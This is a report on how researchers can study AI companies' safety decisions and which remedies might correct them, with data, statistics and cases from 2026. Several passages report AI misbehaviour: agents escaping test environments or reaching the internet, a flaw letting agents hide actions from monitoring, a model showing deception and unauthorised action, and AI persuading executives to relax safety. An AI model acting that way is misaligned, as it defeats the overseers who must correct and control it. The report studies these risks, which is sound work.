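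On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would raise the limit in stages as they proved they could handle the risks of each stage. Altman and Brockman also want common safety standards, so that a careful company does not lose to a careless one. OpenAI would track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has begun publishing its own figures. But companies calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. Until they agree on one method, a company could not use a rival's figure to check whether the rival was keeping to a shared limit.

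## Research methods and what each can show

Outsiders who know only that a company released a model three weeks early cannot tell why it did so. The executives may have wanted the money, sincerely thought the risk was small, or talked one another into agreement. Staff who knew of a fault may have kept quiet, or the company may have become used to releasing models before testing is finished. Counting more early releases would not show why they happened, because the counts would fit all five explanations equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

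To make progress, a researcher has to look for things that would differ from one explanation to another.

| Explanation | Private risk estimates before any discussion | Facts known but not raised | Exceptions to safety rules over time | Conduct after a change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Realistic, even among people who favour release | Few, because decision-makers know the danger | Cluster around commercial deadlines | Changes quickly |
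| Biased belief | Low, especially among those who would gain | Few, but people explain away the unwelcome ones | Follow whichever evidence favours release | Changes slowly, after estimates do |
| Groupthink | Varied at first, uniform after discussion | Doubts that members had and dropped | No particular trend | Changes little under the same leader |
| Silence | Higher among staff than among decision-makers | Many | No particular trend | Changes little unless staff feel safer |
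| Drift | Low in every team | Few, because people report problems and accept them | Each goes slightly further than the last | Changes little |

In the first section's invented example, the chief executive who knowingly took the gamble would have written down a 1% chance of disaster before the meeting, and the one who misjudged it would have written 0.1%. Changes in pay can also help distinguish these cases. Suppose the company stops paying bonuses for on-time releases. If releases slow within weeks while everyone's risk estimates stay the same, the bonus had been getting people to move faster even though they knew the danger. If the estimates rise first and releases slow afterwards, the bonus had probably been distorting people's beliefs about the risk.

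Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. A close group that has discussed a model for months may give uniformly low estimates just before it votes, which would look like drift. Researchers therefore need estimates made before the first discussion, and records of several decisions. Companies hold nearly all of this evidence, and the methods differ mainly in how much of it researchers can obtain.

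### Documents and court records

A historian studying a safety decision puts what people wrote in date order and compares it with what they said later. Memos written before the outcome are useful because hindsight could not have influenced them.

Internal documents can show that a company knew more than it said in public. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release millions of pages of them. In a 1963 memo, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo makes it unlikely that the company acted out of honest ignorance, although it doesn't prove what any one executive believed 31 years later.

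Researchers have nothing comparable for AI companies. Barkett and colleagues had to work from historical cases and public documents, including OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident, and a company chooses what to put in such a report. Lawsuits will probably produce more evidence. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has already put sworn testimony about the 2023 board crisis into the public record.

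The most useful records may be chat messages. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a memoir by an engineer who left the company in 2025, describes a workplace that ran almost entirely on the messaging service Slack. Executives regularly joined discussions there, and the engineer received only about ten emails during his time at the company. A court or regulator that obtained the Slack messages might follow a release decision hour by hour. But lawyers ask only for records that bear on their case, and employees who expect a lawsuit may discuss sensitive matters by phone.

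Researchers can also misread documents if they don't know the organization's rules. Diane Vaughan at first mistook NASA's formal waivers for violations of its rules. A researcher who finds that an AI company "accepted" a risk needs to know whether that was an unusual step or a routine part of review.

### Interviews and insider memoirs

Interviewers can discover causes that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems, for 30 minutes each. One said that engineers might withhold details from a safety team because they thought the team was not "technical enough". Another had worked at a company that paid staff a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. The interviews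 also suggested that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can blame them for knowing about them. If AI companies do this, documents that list few hazards are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Martelaro and colleagues had difficulty getting people to talk. They approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and 22% took part. Two asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to answer. The researchers suspected that people were reluctant because knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. If so, the people who know most about serious risks would stay away.

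Interviews are better at revealing fear than bias. An engineer knows whether she kept quiet because she was afraid of her manager, but she probably doesn't know whether owning shares in the company has lowered her estimate of a danger, because people with this bias feel objective. An interviewer would learn more about her bias by asking her to judge a test report than by asking whether she is biased.

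A memoir also shows only the part of a company that one person saw. The OpenAI engineer joined in May 2024, when the company had just over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000. He wrote that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed. The safety staff focused more on practical risks, such as self-harm and biological weapons, than on AI systems that seek power. He also warned that teams differed greatly, and secrecy kept him from telling anyone in detail what he was working on.

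Comparing accounts from insiders with different sympathies is useful. One engineer, who remembered OpenAI fondly, described building its coding product Codex in seven weeks and working until 11 or midnight most nights. David Robinson, who left in protest, also described the company as rushing from one launch to the next. Because they had opposite reasons for mentioning the pace, their agreement about it is good evidence. They disagree about whether the pace is dangerous, and resolving that requires other evidence, such as the number of tests that teams skipped.

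### Watching people decide

An observer in the room doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Like the research assistant in Amy Edmondson's hospital study, she should work without knowing which teams have the worst records, because that knowledge could affect what she notices.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors read a company's informal analyses and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as well as its official test results. An auditor could compare a tester's rough notes with the summary that executives received and list the facts the summary left out. The paper also recommends that auditors judge whether a company actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident, since a written policy doesn't show that it does.

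People may behave differently when they know someone is watching. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Tara Behrend describes surgical students who trained with an AI system that recorded their mistakes. They feared the recordings and performed unnaturally. A safety committee might likewise ask more questions than usual while METR's staff were present.

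The length of a visit limits which causes an observer can see. In six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators could reconstruct an incident, but an observer would need years to watch a company's standards drift. Apollo's four-month stay should cover more decisions, and people may relax as they get used to the visitors.

### Safety-climate surveys

Surveys can reach people whom an observer would never meet. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, according to *SEIR model and simulation research on unsafe psychological state propagation*. Researchers have since developed validated scales, which are sets of questions checked for consistency and for a connection with real behaviour. One scale for the construction industry uses 37 indicators to assess eight parts of safety climate.

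Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to compare safety climate with personal factors such as conscientiousness, knowledge and motivation. How safely people behaved depended most on their safety knowledge and motivation, but a group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, cite this and other meta-analyses as showing that climate is a robust predictor of safety.

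Safety climate predicts injuries reliably but weakly. Many of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured climate and accidents at the same time, so a low climate score could have been a result of accidents rather than a cause. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions. A group's climate correlated at −0.24 with its later injuries, so climate accounted for about 6% of the differences in injuries between groups. Earlier injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate. A poor climate score at OpenAI in August 2026 might therefore have been a result of the Hugging Face incident and only weak evidence about its cause.

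The correlation between climate and injuries was only −0.08 for injuries that needed more than basic first aid. That figure comes from two studies, and the difference could be due to chance. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, perhaps because the workplace had changed in the meantime. Both results give reason to doubt that a survey could predict an AI disaster years ahead.

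Rare outcomes are hard to predict even with a good measure. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* reports a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, of whom 1,875 described an unfavourable safety climate but only 77 had been injured at work in the past year. Even if all 77 had been among the 1,875, about 96% of the people in unfavourable climates would have been uninjured. Frontier AI companies have had none of the catastrophes they most want to prevent, so nobody can calculate how well any measure correlates with them.

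Unreported injuries add to the difficulty. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries. According to research cited in *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress*, a poor safety climate may also make workers less likely to report injuries. In that case, studies that rely on reported injuries would underestimate the effect of climate.

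Surveys can show whether staff think their managers would accept a delay for safety. Beus and colleagues found that how committed to safety workers thought their managers were was the most consistent predictor of later injuries. The 29 survey scales they examined had between 3 and 69 questions, and many included unrelated ones, some of which asked how dangerous the job was. Those answers don't show how well an employer handles safety, since firefighting is dangerous even with an excellent employer. At an AI company, "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?" would similarly measure risk perception, so it belongs in a separate part of the questionnaire.

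### What 400 answers can establish

Suppose an AI company sends a survey to all 5,000 employees. Of the 400 who reply, 60% say they fear retaliation for raising safety concerns. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a news report might put the true share between 55% and 65%.

That formula assumes that the 400 respondents are a random sample. The survey shows only that 240 people reported fear, 160 did not, and 4,600 did not answer. The true share could be anywhere from about 5% (240 ÷ 5,000), if none of the 4,600 is afraid, to about 97% (4,840 ÷ 5,000), if all of them are. Frightened people may be more eager to complain, or too frightened to open the survey, so the 60% could be too high or too low.

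A smaller survey could give a much narrower range. Suppose the researcher picks 400 employees at random and keeps contacting them until 360 have replied, and 60% of these report fear. If none of the 40 who didn't reply are afraid, the share among all 400 is 54%. If all 40 are, it is 64%. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 49% to 69%, which is still far more useful than the larger survey's 5% to 97%. Both ranges hold only if people answer truthfully.

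### Ratings of published frameworks

Outsiders who cannot survey anyone can still read what the companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores partly reflect how new the field is.

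Some of the criteria concern culture.

| Company | Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | Attention to risk in daily work | Protection for staff who speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Nvidia | Not singled out | 75% | Not singled out |
| OpenAI | Not singled out | Not singled out | 25% |

These scores rate only the text of the frameworks. Nvidia's framework mentions regular safety drills and describes awareness of risk as part of engineers' daily work. xAI's says the company may survey employees about future developments in AI. Nobody checked whether any drill or survey took place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its capabilities, although its framework had promised to share test results. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions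 a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise that the company won't retaliate. That score doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff fear retaliation more or less than xAI's staff do.

Ratings also depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered conduct such as publishing safety research, gave Google DeepMind the same score but gave Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, but a rating by someone with no connection to G42 would have been more convincing.

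Unlike most evidence about culture, these ratings are easy to check, because Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores. They also applied the same criteria to successive versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had replaced "would" with "may" in several promises between February and August 2025. Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether frameworks loosen after a rival's release, which researchers could do by comparing every company's versions in this way.

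### Experiments on groups

Only an experiment lets the researcher decide who faces which conditions. Suppose she wants to know whether safety committees do better when members write down their evidence before talking. She gives every group the same invented file on an AI model, in which each member has some facts the others lack, and tells a randomly chosen half of the groups to write first. Differences in talent and temperament should then roughly balance out, so a large gap in results would probably be due to the writing. The race experiment in the section on competition had no comparison group of this kind.

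Suppose 40% of groups normally reach the right decision, and the researcher hopes that writing first raises this to 60%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if writing makes no difference. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of groups she needs in each condition is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

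The required sample size is 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94 groups per condition. Two conditions with groups of four therefore require about 750 people. The researcher has to count groups rather than individuals, because four people who have talked to each other do not give four independent results.

If writing first raised success only from 40% to 50%, a researcher would need about 385 groups per condition, or nearly 3,100 people in total, to detect the difference. The gap in the original hidden-profile experiment was 65 points, large enough to detect with fewer than ten groups per condition. This helps explain why psychologists are more certain that groups overlook unshared facts than they are about how to prevent it.

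Recruiting 750 students is feasible, but recruiting that many people who work on AI safety would be much harder. A sensible compromise is to run the full experiment with students and repeat it with a few dozen professionals. That second sample would be too small for a firm result, but it could show whether professionals behave very differently from students. The invented file must also have a right answer so that the researcher can score the groups, whereas real committees often never learn whether they were right.

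### Tabletop exercises and simulations

In a tabletop exercise, people play roles such as chief executive, safety lead and regulator while a facilitator announces events. The facilitator might begin with a 3 a.m. alert that an AI agent has left its test environment, and the players might discover that none of them knows who is authorized to stop the training run. An exercise can expose gaps like this in a few hours, before a real emergency.

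Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) described patterns from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Their evidence came from the people who ran the games, who saw races between players destabilise the game world. But players know that nothing is at stake, and the facilitator's choices affect what they do. If the facilitator tells every group that a rival is ahead, researchers cannot tell what effect the news had. Telling a random half of the groups would make the exercise an experiment, but it would then need about as many groups as any other experiment.

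Language models can play the roles at far lower cost than people. A researcher gives each copy of a model a role and some facts, lets the copies talk, and repeats the meeting thousands of times with small changes. The most convincing simulations compare the models with human players. In Gao and Bai's hiring game, for example, AI agents and people both converged on a few groups of candidates. In a 2024 study of a war game, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models and national security experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in some choices.

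Researchers have good reasons not to treat executives simulated by a language model as real ones. A model has no shares to lose and no colleagues to face the next day. Its training data probably includes the famous group experiments, so it may repeat their published results when given a similar task. Training may also have made it unusually agreeable, which could distort a study of groupthink. Running more meetings between copies of the same model reduces random error but not these biases. Simulations are most useful for testing a study's instructions and choosing which conditions to try on people.

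### Before and after a shock

A stock market listing, a new law or a change in pay sometimes alters incentives at real companies. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is an example, because most of its staff's stock units depended on it. The whole industry was also reacting to that summer's incidents, so comparing Anthropic before and after the listing would be misleading. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change at a company that did not list from the change at Anthropic.

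Suppose Anthropic spent an average of 40 days testing each model before its listing and 55 days afterwards, while OpenAI went from 42 days to 47. Anthropic's increase was 15 days and OpenAI's was 5, so the estimated effect of listing is 10 days. This estimate is right only if testing times at the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In reality, OpenAI was preparing its own listing and had just had a security failure, and Anthropic had let METR's staff in the month before. With only one company in each group, a study could not separate the effects of these events from the effect of Anthropic's listing.

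Companies also choose when to go public, perhaps because they expect to change anyway, so later changes may not be caused by the listing. In a 2015 study of listings and innovation, the economist Shai Bernstein addressed this problem by comparing companies that went public with others that applied and then withdrew. He used stock market movements just after companies applied, because a falling market made some withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. He found that the quality of companies' inventions declined after they went public. The approach needs hundreds of companies, and only a handful train frontier models.

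Once a company has listed, researchers can also compare its safety decisions with its quarterly results. In 2017 Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher workplace injury rates at companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers under pressure to meet forecasts seem to have increased workloads and cut spending. A researcher could check whether Anthropic shortens its tests towards the end of a difficult quarter, but would need several years of data.

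Laws that cover every company at once leave no comparison group. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 for all large developers, so any change that year could also be due to more capable models. But many of its duties apply only to the largest developers. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold for those duties, if they found enough of them.

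### Anonymity, money and access

A promise of anonymity gives survey respondents little protection in a small team. If three of four members openly praise their manager, and the team's average rating of the manager on a five-point scale is 4, the manager can guess that the fourth member answered 1. Researchers usually avoid this by publishing results only for larger groups. They also have to make sure that nobody can work out a small group's results by subtraction, because figures for a department of 12 and for 10 of its members reveal the average of the other two.

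Executives' anonymity is especially hard to protect in surveys because there are so few of them, yet their judgement matters most at an AI company. *Safety First* (2026), which measured psychological safety with 11 questions based on Edmondson's work, left executives out of its comparison of ranks because its sample included too few. Combining responses from executives at several companies would help, provided that no company saw its own results separately.

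A coin toss can protect survey respondents further. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers truthfully on tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person is afraid. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 15 from frightened people who tossed tails. Since only about half of the respondents tossed tails, about 30% of all staff are afraid. However, with a random sample of 400, the coin toss raises the margin of error from about 4.5 points to 9.

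Interviews carry greater risks. Martelaro and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board, asked participants to sign a consent form, and did not record anyone who objected. But researchers cannot promise to keep interviews confidential if a court orders their release. In 2011 the British authorities used American courts to demand Boston College's recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, whom the interviewers had promised confidentiality until death. OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones during a leak inquiry, so even a message arranging an interview could expose a participant. Notes are safest without names, and researchers should destroy any list linking notes to participants as soon as the ethics board allows.

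Companies can also influence research by paying for it. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness when the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, so sponsors may influence results through the choice of question or comparison. Free access to models and offices can have a similar influence, as with METR's investigation of OpenAI.

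### Designing a credible outside study

An outside researcher should agree on terms with the company before she sees any data. A foundation or several companies together could fund the work, so that no single company could end it. The contract should let her publish without approval, and an independent person should decide whether any passage is too dangerous to publish. She should also register her predictions publicly so that she cannot fit a theory to the results.

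A researcher could follow every major release review at five companies. Before the first discussion, each reviewer would submit a sealed estimate of the risk of a defined harm, along with the highest risk at which they would still release the model. The researcher would list the worrying facts in each reviewer's files and check which came up at the meeting. She would also record every exception to the company's safety rules, with its date and reason.

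A researcher could use the dates on which reviewers receive their shares to help separate the effects of incentives from those of biased belief. Those dates depend partly on when people joined, so reviewers who have read the same test records may have very different amounts of money at stake in a given month. If the ones with more at stake give the same risk estimates as their colleagues but accept a higher risk, incentives are the better explanation. If they give lower risk estimates, money has probably influenced their beliefs. The researcher would need to compare people with similar jobs and experience, since early employees may also differ in other ways.

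Asking for estimates may itself make a committee more careful. To measure that effect, a researcher could collect estimates before a randomly chosen half of the reviews and compare how many worrying facts came up in each half. Five companies that each hold 20 major reviews a year would provide 100 reviews annually. Detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of meetings where every worrying fact was raised would require about 188 reviews, or nearly two years. The study would take longer if reviews at the same company tended to have similar results.

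## Decision procedures meant to correct these faults

Sealed risk estimates would help a researcher study a safety committee, and they would probably help the committee too. Companies and their critics have proposed many other remedies, each suited to particular faults. Researchers have tested some of them far better than others.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates before discussion | Conformity, group polarisation | Experiments on forecasting |
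| Premortem | Optimism, false assurance from past success | Experiments that measured confidence, not results |
| Devil's advocate | Groupthink | Many experiments |
| Written replies to objections | Silence because speaking up seems futile | Argument only |
| Safety staff with a veto and a line to the board | Pressure from executives who want to launch | Comparisons of banks |
| Pay that doesn't depend on launch dates | Incentive misalignment | A field experiment with loan officers |
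| Limits fixed before results are known | Motivated reasoning | Medical trials before and after a rule change |
| Safety case | A reversed burden of proof | Argument and case histories |
| Evaluators inside companies | Structural secrecy, weak oversight | A field experiment with pollution auditors |

### Estimates, premortems and dissent

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In a 1999 review of experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of the questions came from almanacs and had known answers, whereas the chance that a new model will cause a disaster is unknown.

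Reviewers should share their facts before they reveal their estimates. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts. They also made worse decisions in hidden profiles, which are tasks where a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. A chair who opened the meeting by reading out everyone's estimates would lose some of the benefit of collecting them.

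In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. Barkett and colleagues recommend one before each release. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, whose 1989 experiments he cited, counted the reasons people gave and did not check whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident, which the researchers didn't test.

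A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against the option it favours. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had attacked an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced better solutions than groups with an appointed one, even when everyone knew that the appointed dissenter believed her own argument. In another experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

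The two sets of results are compatible, because Schwenk compared role-played criticism with no criticism, and Nemeth compared it with real dissent. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied about 200 employees and managers and found that groups whose members truly disagreed looked for information in a more balanced way than groups that agreed. Appointing a devil's advocate also helped, but less. So a safety committee would do better to include someone who doubts that the model is safe than to assign someone to play that role. A company whose most worried staff have left may have no such person to appoint.

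In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that had to argue made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members liked the process less and were less willing to accept the decision.

Any of these exercises can become a formality. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes an operating team stop to confirm the patient, the procedure and any concerns. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced it. When Ontario required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found that the death rate changed only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The earlier study also had no comparison hospitals, so its estimate of the benefit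 may be too high. A company that made premortems compulsory should expect a result closer to Ontario's unless its executives visibly changed their minds after the first few.

### Objections, vetoes and pay

Barkett and colleagues want companies to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it upwards through people who are not under pressure to launch. Nobody seems to have tested this at a technology company. A written reply would at least show the objector that someone had read her concern, and an investigator could later compare the reply with what happened. But managers can keep writing "risk accepted", much as NASA waived its own launch restriction for flight after flight.

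A safety team that can stop a release doesn't have to persuade the company's leaders. The closest evidence comes from banks. Vincent Aebi and colleagues found in 2012 that shareholders lost less in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. This may be because cautious banks were more likely to choose that arrangement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release on its own, because OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

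OpenAI proposed a stronger check on training in September 2026. Several senior managers would review each large reinforcement learning run, and any of them could veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Suppose each of three managers would overlook a dangerous run 40% of the time. If they judge independently, all three would overlook it only about 6% of the time (0.4³). But they would also block more safe runs than a single reviewer would. If each would wrongly block a safe run 10% of the time, together they would block 27% of safe runs. The veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one cautious person is enough to stop the group. Most of the protection disappears if two of the managers defer to the third. The reviewers include research leaders and the chief scientist, who also want the training to succeed.

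People may also fail to use a veto they have because no one doubts the reasons for going ahead. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop the job. On 20 April 2010 the crew puzzled over a worrying pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The rig exploded that evening, and 11 people died.

Making a pause the default can reduce the courage needed to stop a training run. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, a serious alert about a run pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under the September guidelines, the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time. These rules put the burden of proof back on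 those who want to continue, but they don't help if the software misses the problem or if tired staff learn to clear alerts quickly.

The best evidence on pay comes from a field experiment that tested the opposite of the remedy. A large American bank moved some loan officers from fixed salaries to pay that rose with the volume of loans. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David found that these officers made roughly 30% more loans and the default rate rose by nearly as much. A bank learns within a year or two which loans were bad, so it can correct its mistake, but an AI company may go years without learning whether a hurried test mattered. Removing a launch bonus also wouldn't change the incentive that comes from owning shares.

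OpenAI's guidelines would make the managers responsible for a training run answer for its safety documents and for the response to any incident, and both would affect their performance reviews. This could backfire if reviewers count incidents instead of judging how well managers handled them. A manager would then have a reason to call an escape a software fault. Cristina Banks described the same problem with bonuses for accident-free work.

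### Limits fixed in advance and safety cases

A company has less room for motivated reasoning if it decides, before seeing any results, which ones would stop a release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this. The company first states how much risk it will tolerate, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. It then pairs capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds, so that if a model can do a certain hacking task, safeguards must reach a certain measured strength. Most of this work can come before the final training run, so that only the measurements remain when the pressure to launch is highest. In aviation the regulator sets the tolerance, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but AI companies would have to set their own until a government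 did.

Trials in medicine show how much it can matter to commit in advance to a measure of success. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, but the size of the drop suggests that many earlier researchers had chosen their measure of success after seeing the data.

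A company's safety framework is less binding than a trial registration, which can't be withdrawn, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Vague thresholds give a company nearly as much freedom as rewriting does. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would make the commitment firmer.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers also make such an argument before developing a system. A test report lists what testers found, but a safety case must also explain why the findings are enough, so a critic can point out a missing step. In the earlier story of the moving launch dates, a safety case would have had to mention the unfinished test.

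There seems to be no controlled evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which the official inquiry under Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they looked for evidence to confirm this instead of looking for hazards.

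OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines recommend useful evidence, such as tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and thresholds for how often a model may notice that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern how staff or customers use the finished model.

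### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator inside a company can find problems that no published framework describes. In a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

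Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat would report more truthfully if they depended less on the companies they inspected. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

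No AI company has an arrangement like this. Even METR, which can publish what it finds at Anthropic without approval, works there only because Anthropic let it in. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have their own source of money and a right of access that doesn't depend on the company. Gujarat's factories could not refuse the new auditors because the regulator required audits, so the same remedy for AI would probably need a law. The auditors in Gujarat also repeated a standard measurement, but there is none for whether a model is deceptive, so two evaluators could honestly disagree.

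### AI systems as advisers

An AI system might make a good devil's advocate because it has no career to lose. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 96 people in 24 groups. In each group, three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option from the seniors. In one version, an AI system regularly posted its own questions and counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own so that nobody could tell who had objected.

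Juniors rated the experience 4.9 on average with the counterarguments, compared with 3.8 without AI. With the private channel, their rating fell to 2.9 and their sense of psychological safety fell from 4.3 to 3.2, although the researchers had designed the channel to protect them. Several juniors had watched the seniors ignore their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. An objection may be less persuasive when nobody openly holds it, which fits Nemeth's results on sincerity.

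Final decisions largely stayed the same in both versions. The experiment had only 24 juniors, split between the two versions, and its tasks had no right answer, so it can't show whether AI would improve a decision. It still gives a company a reason to be careful with anonymous channels that nobody has to answer.

An AI adviser could also make executives worse at judging risk. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right, and they rated the flattering answers as better. An AI could similarly flatter a chief executive who wants to launch and asks whether her reasons are sound. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) consider a misaligned system that deliberately persuades a chief executive to relax safety standards. They asked eight researchers about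 this scenario and four similar ones. Most found the scenarios fairly realistic, but the group disagreed widely about which was the most dangerous, and it was too small to provide an estimate of the risk.

A committee at an AI company may consult the model it is reviewing, or a closely related one trained on similar data. If every member does so before making an estimate, the estimates are no longer independent of one another. Members could write down their own views first and then ask a rival company's model for objections. This is a reasonable guess about what would help, but nobody has tested it.

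### When companies stopped in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI stopped or held back work at least four times.

| OpenAI's decision | Trigger | Cost | Prior rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and a longer one for its largest run | The Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | None cited for the general pause |
| Halt on Astra work that lacked stricter security, from 7 August | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Delays to Astra's development and release | The Preparedness Framework |
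| 11-day halt to its most advanced training in September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days of training | A rule for pausing a suspect run, not the whole company |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Tests found more deception and unauthorised action | One skipped release | None cited |

OpenAI's posts attribute these decisions to "we" without naming anyone. Altman announced the August training pause, but it is unclear whether he, the advisory group or the research leaders first wanted it. OpenAI has not said what any of the decisions cost. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a continuing expense. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause.

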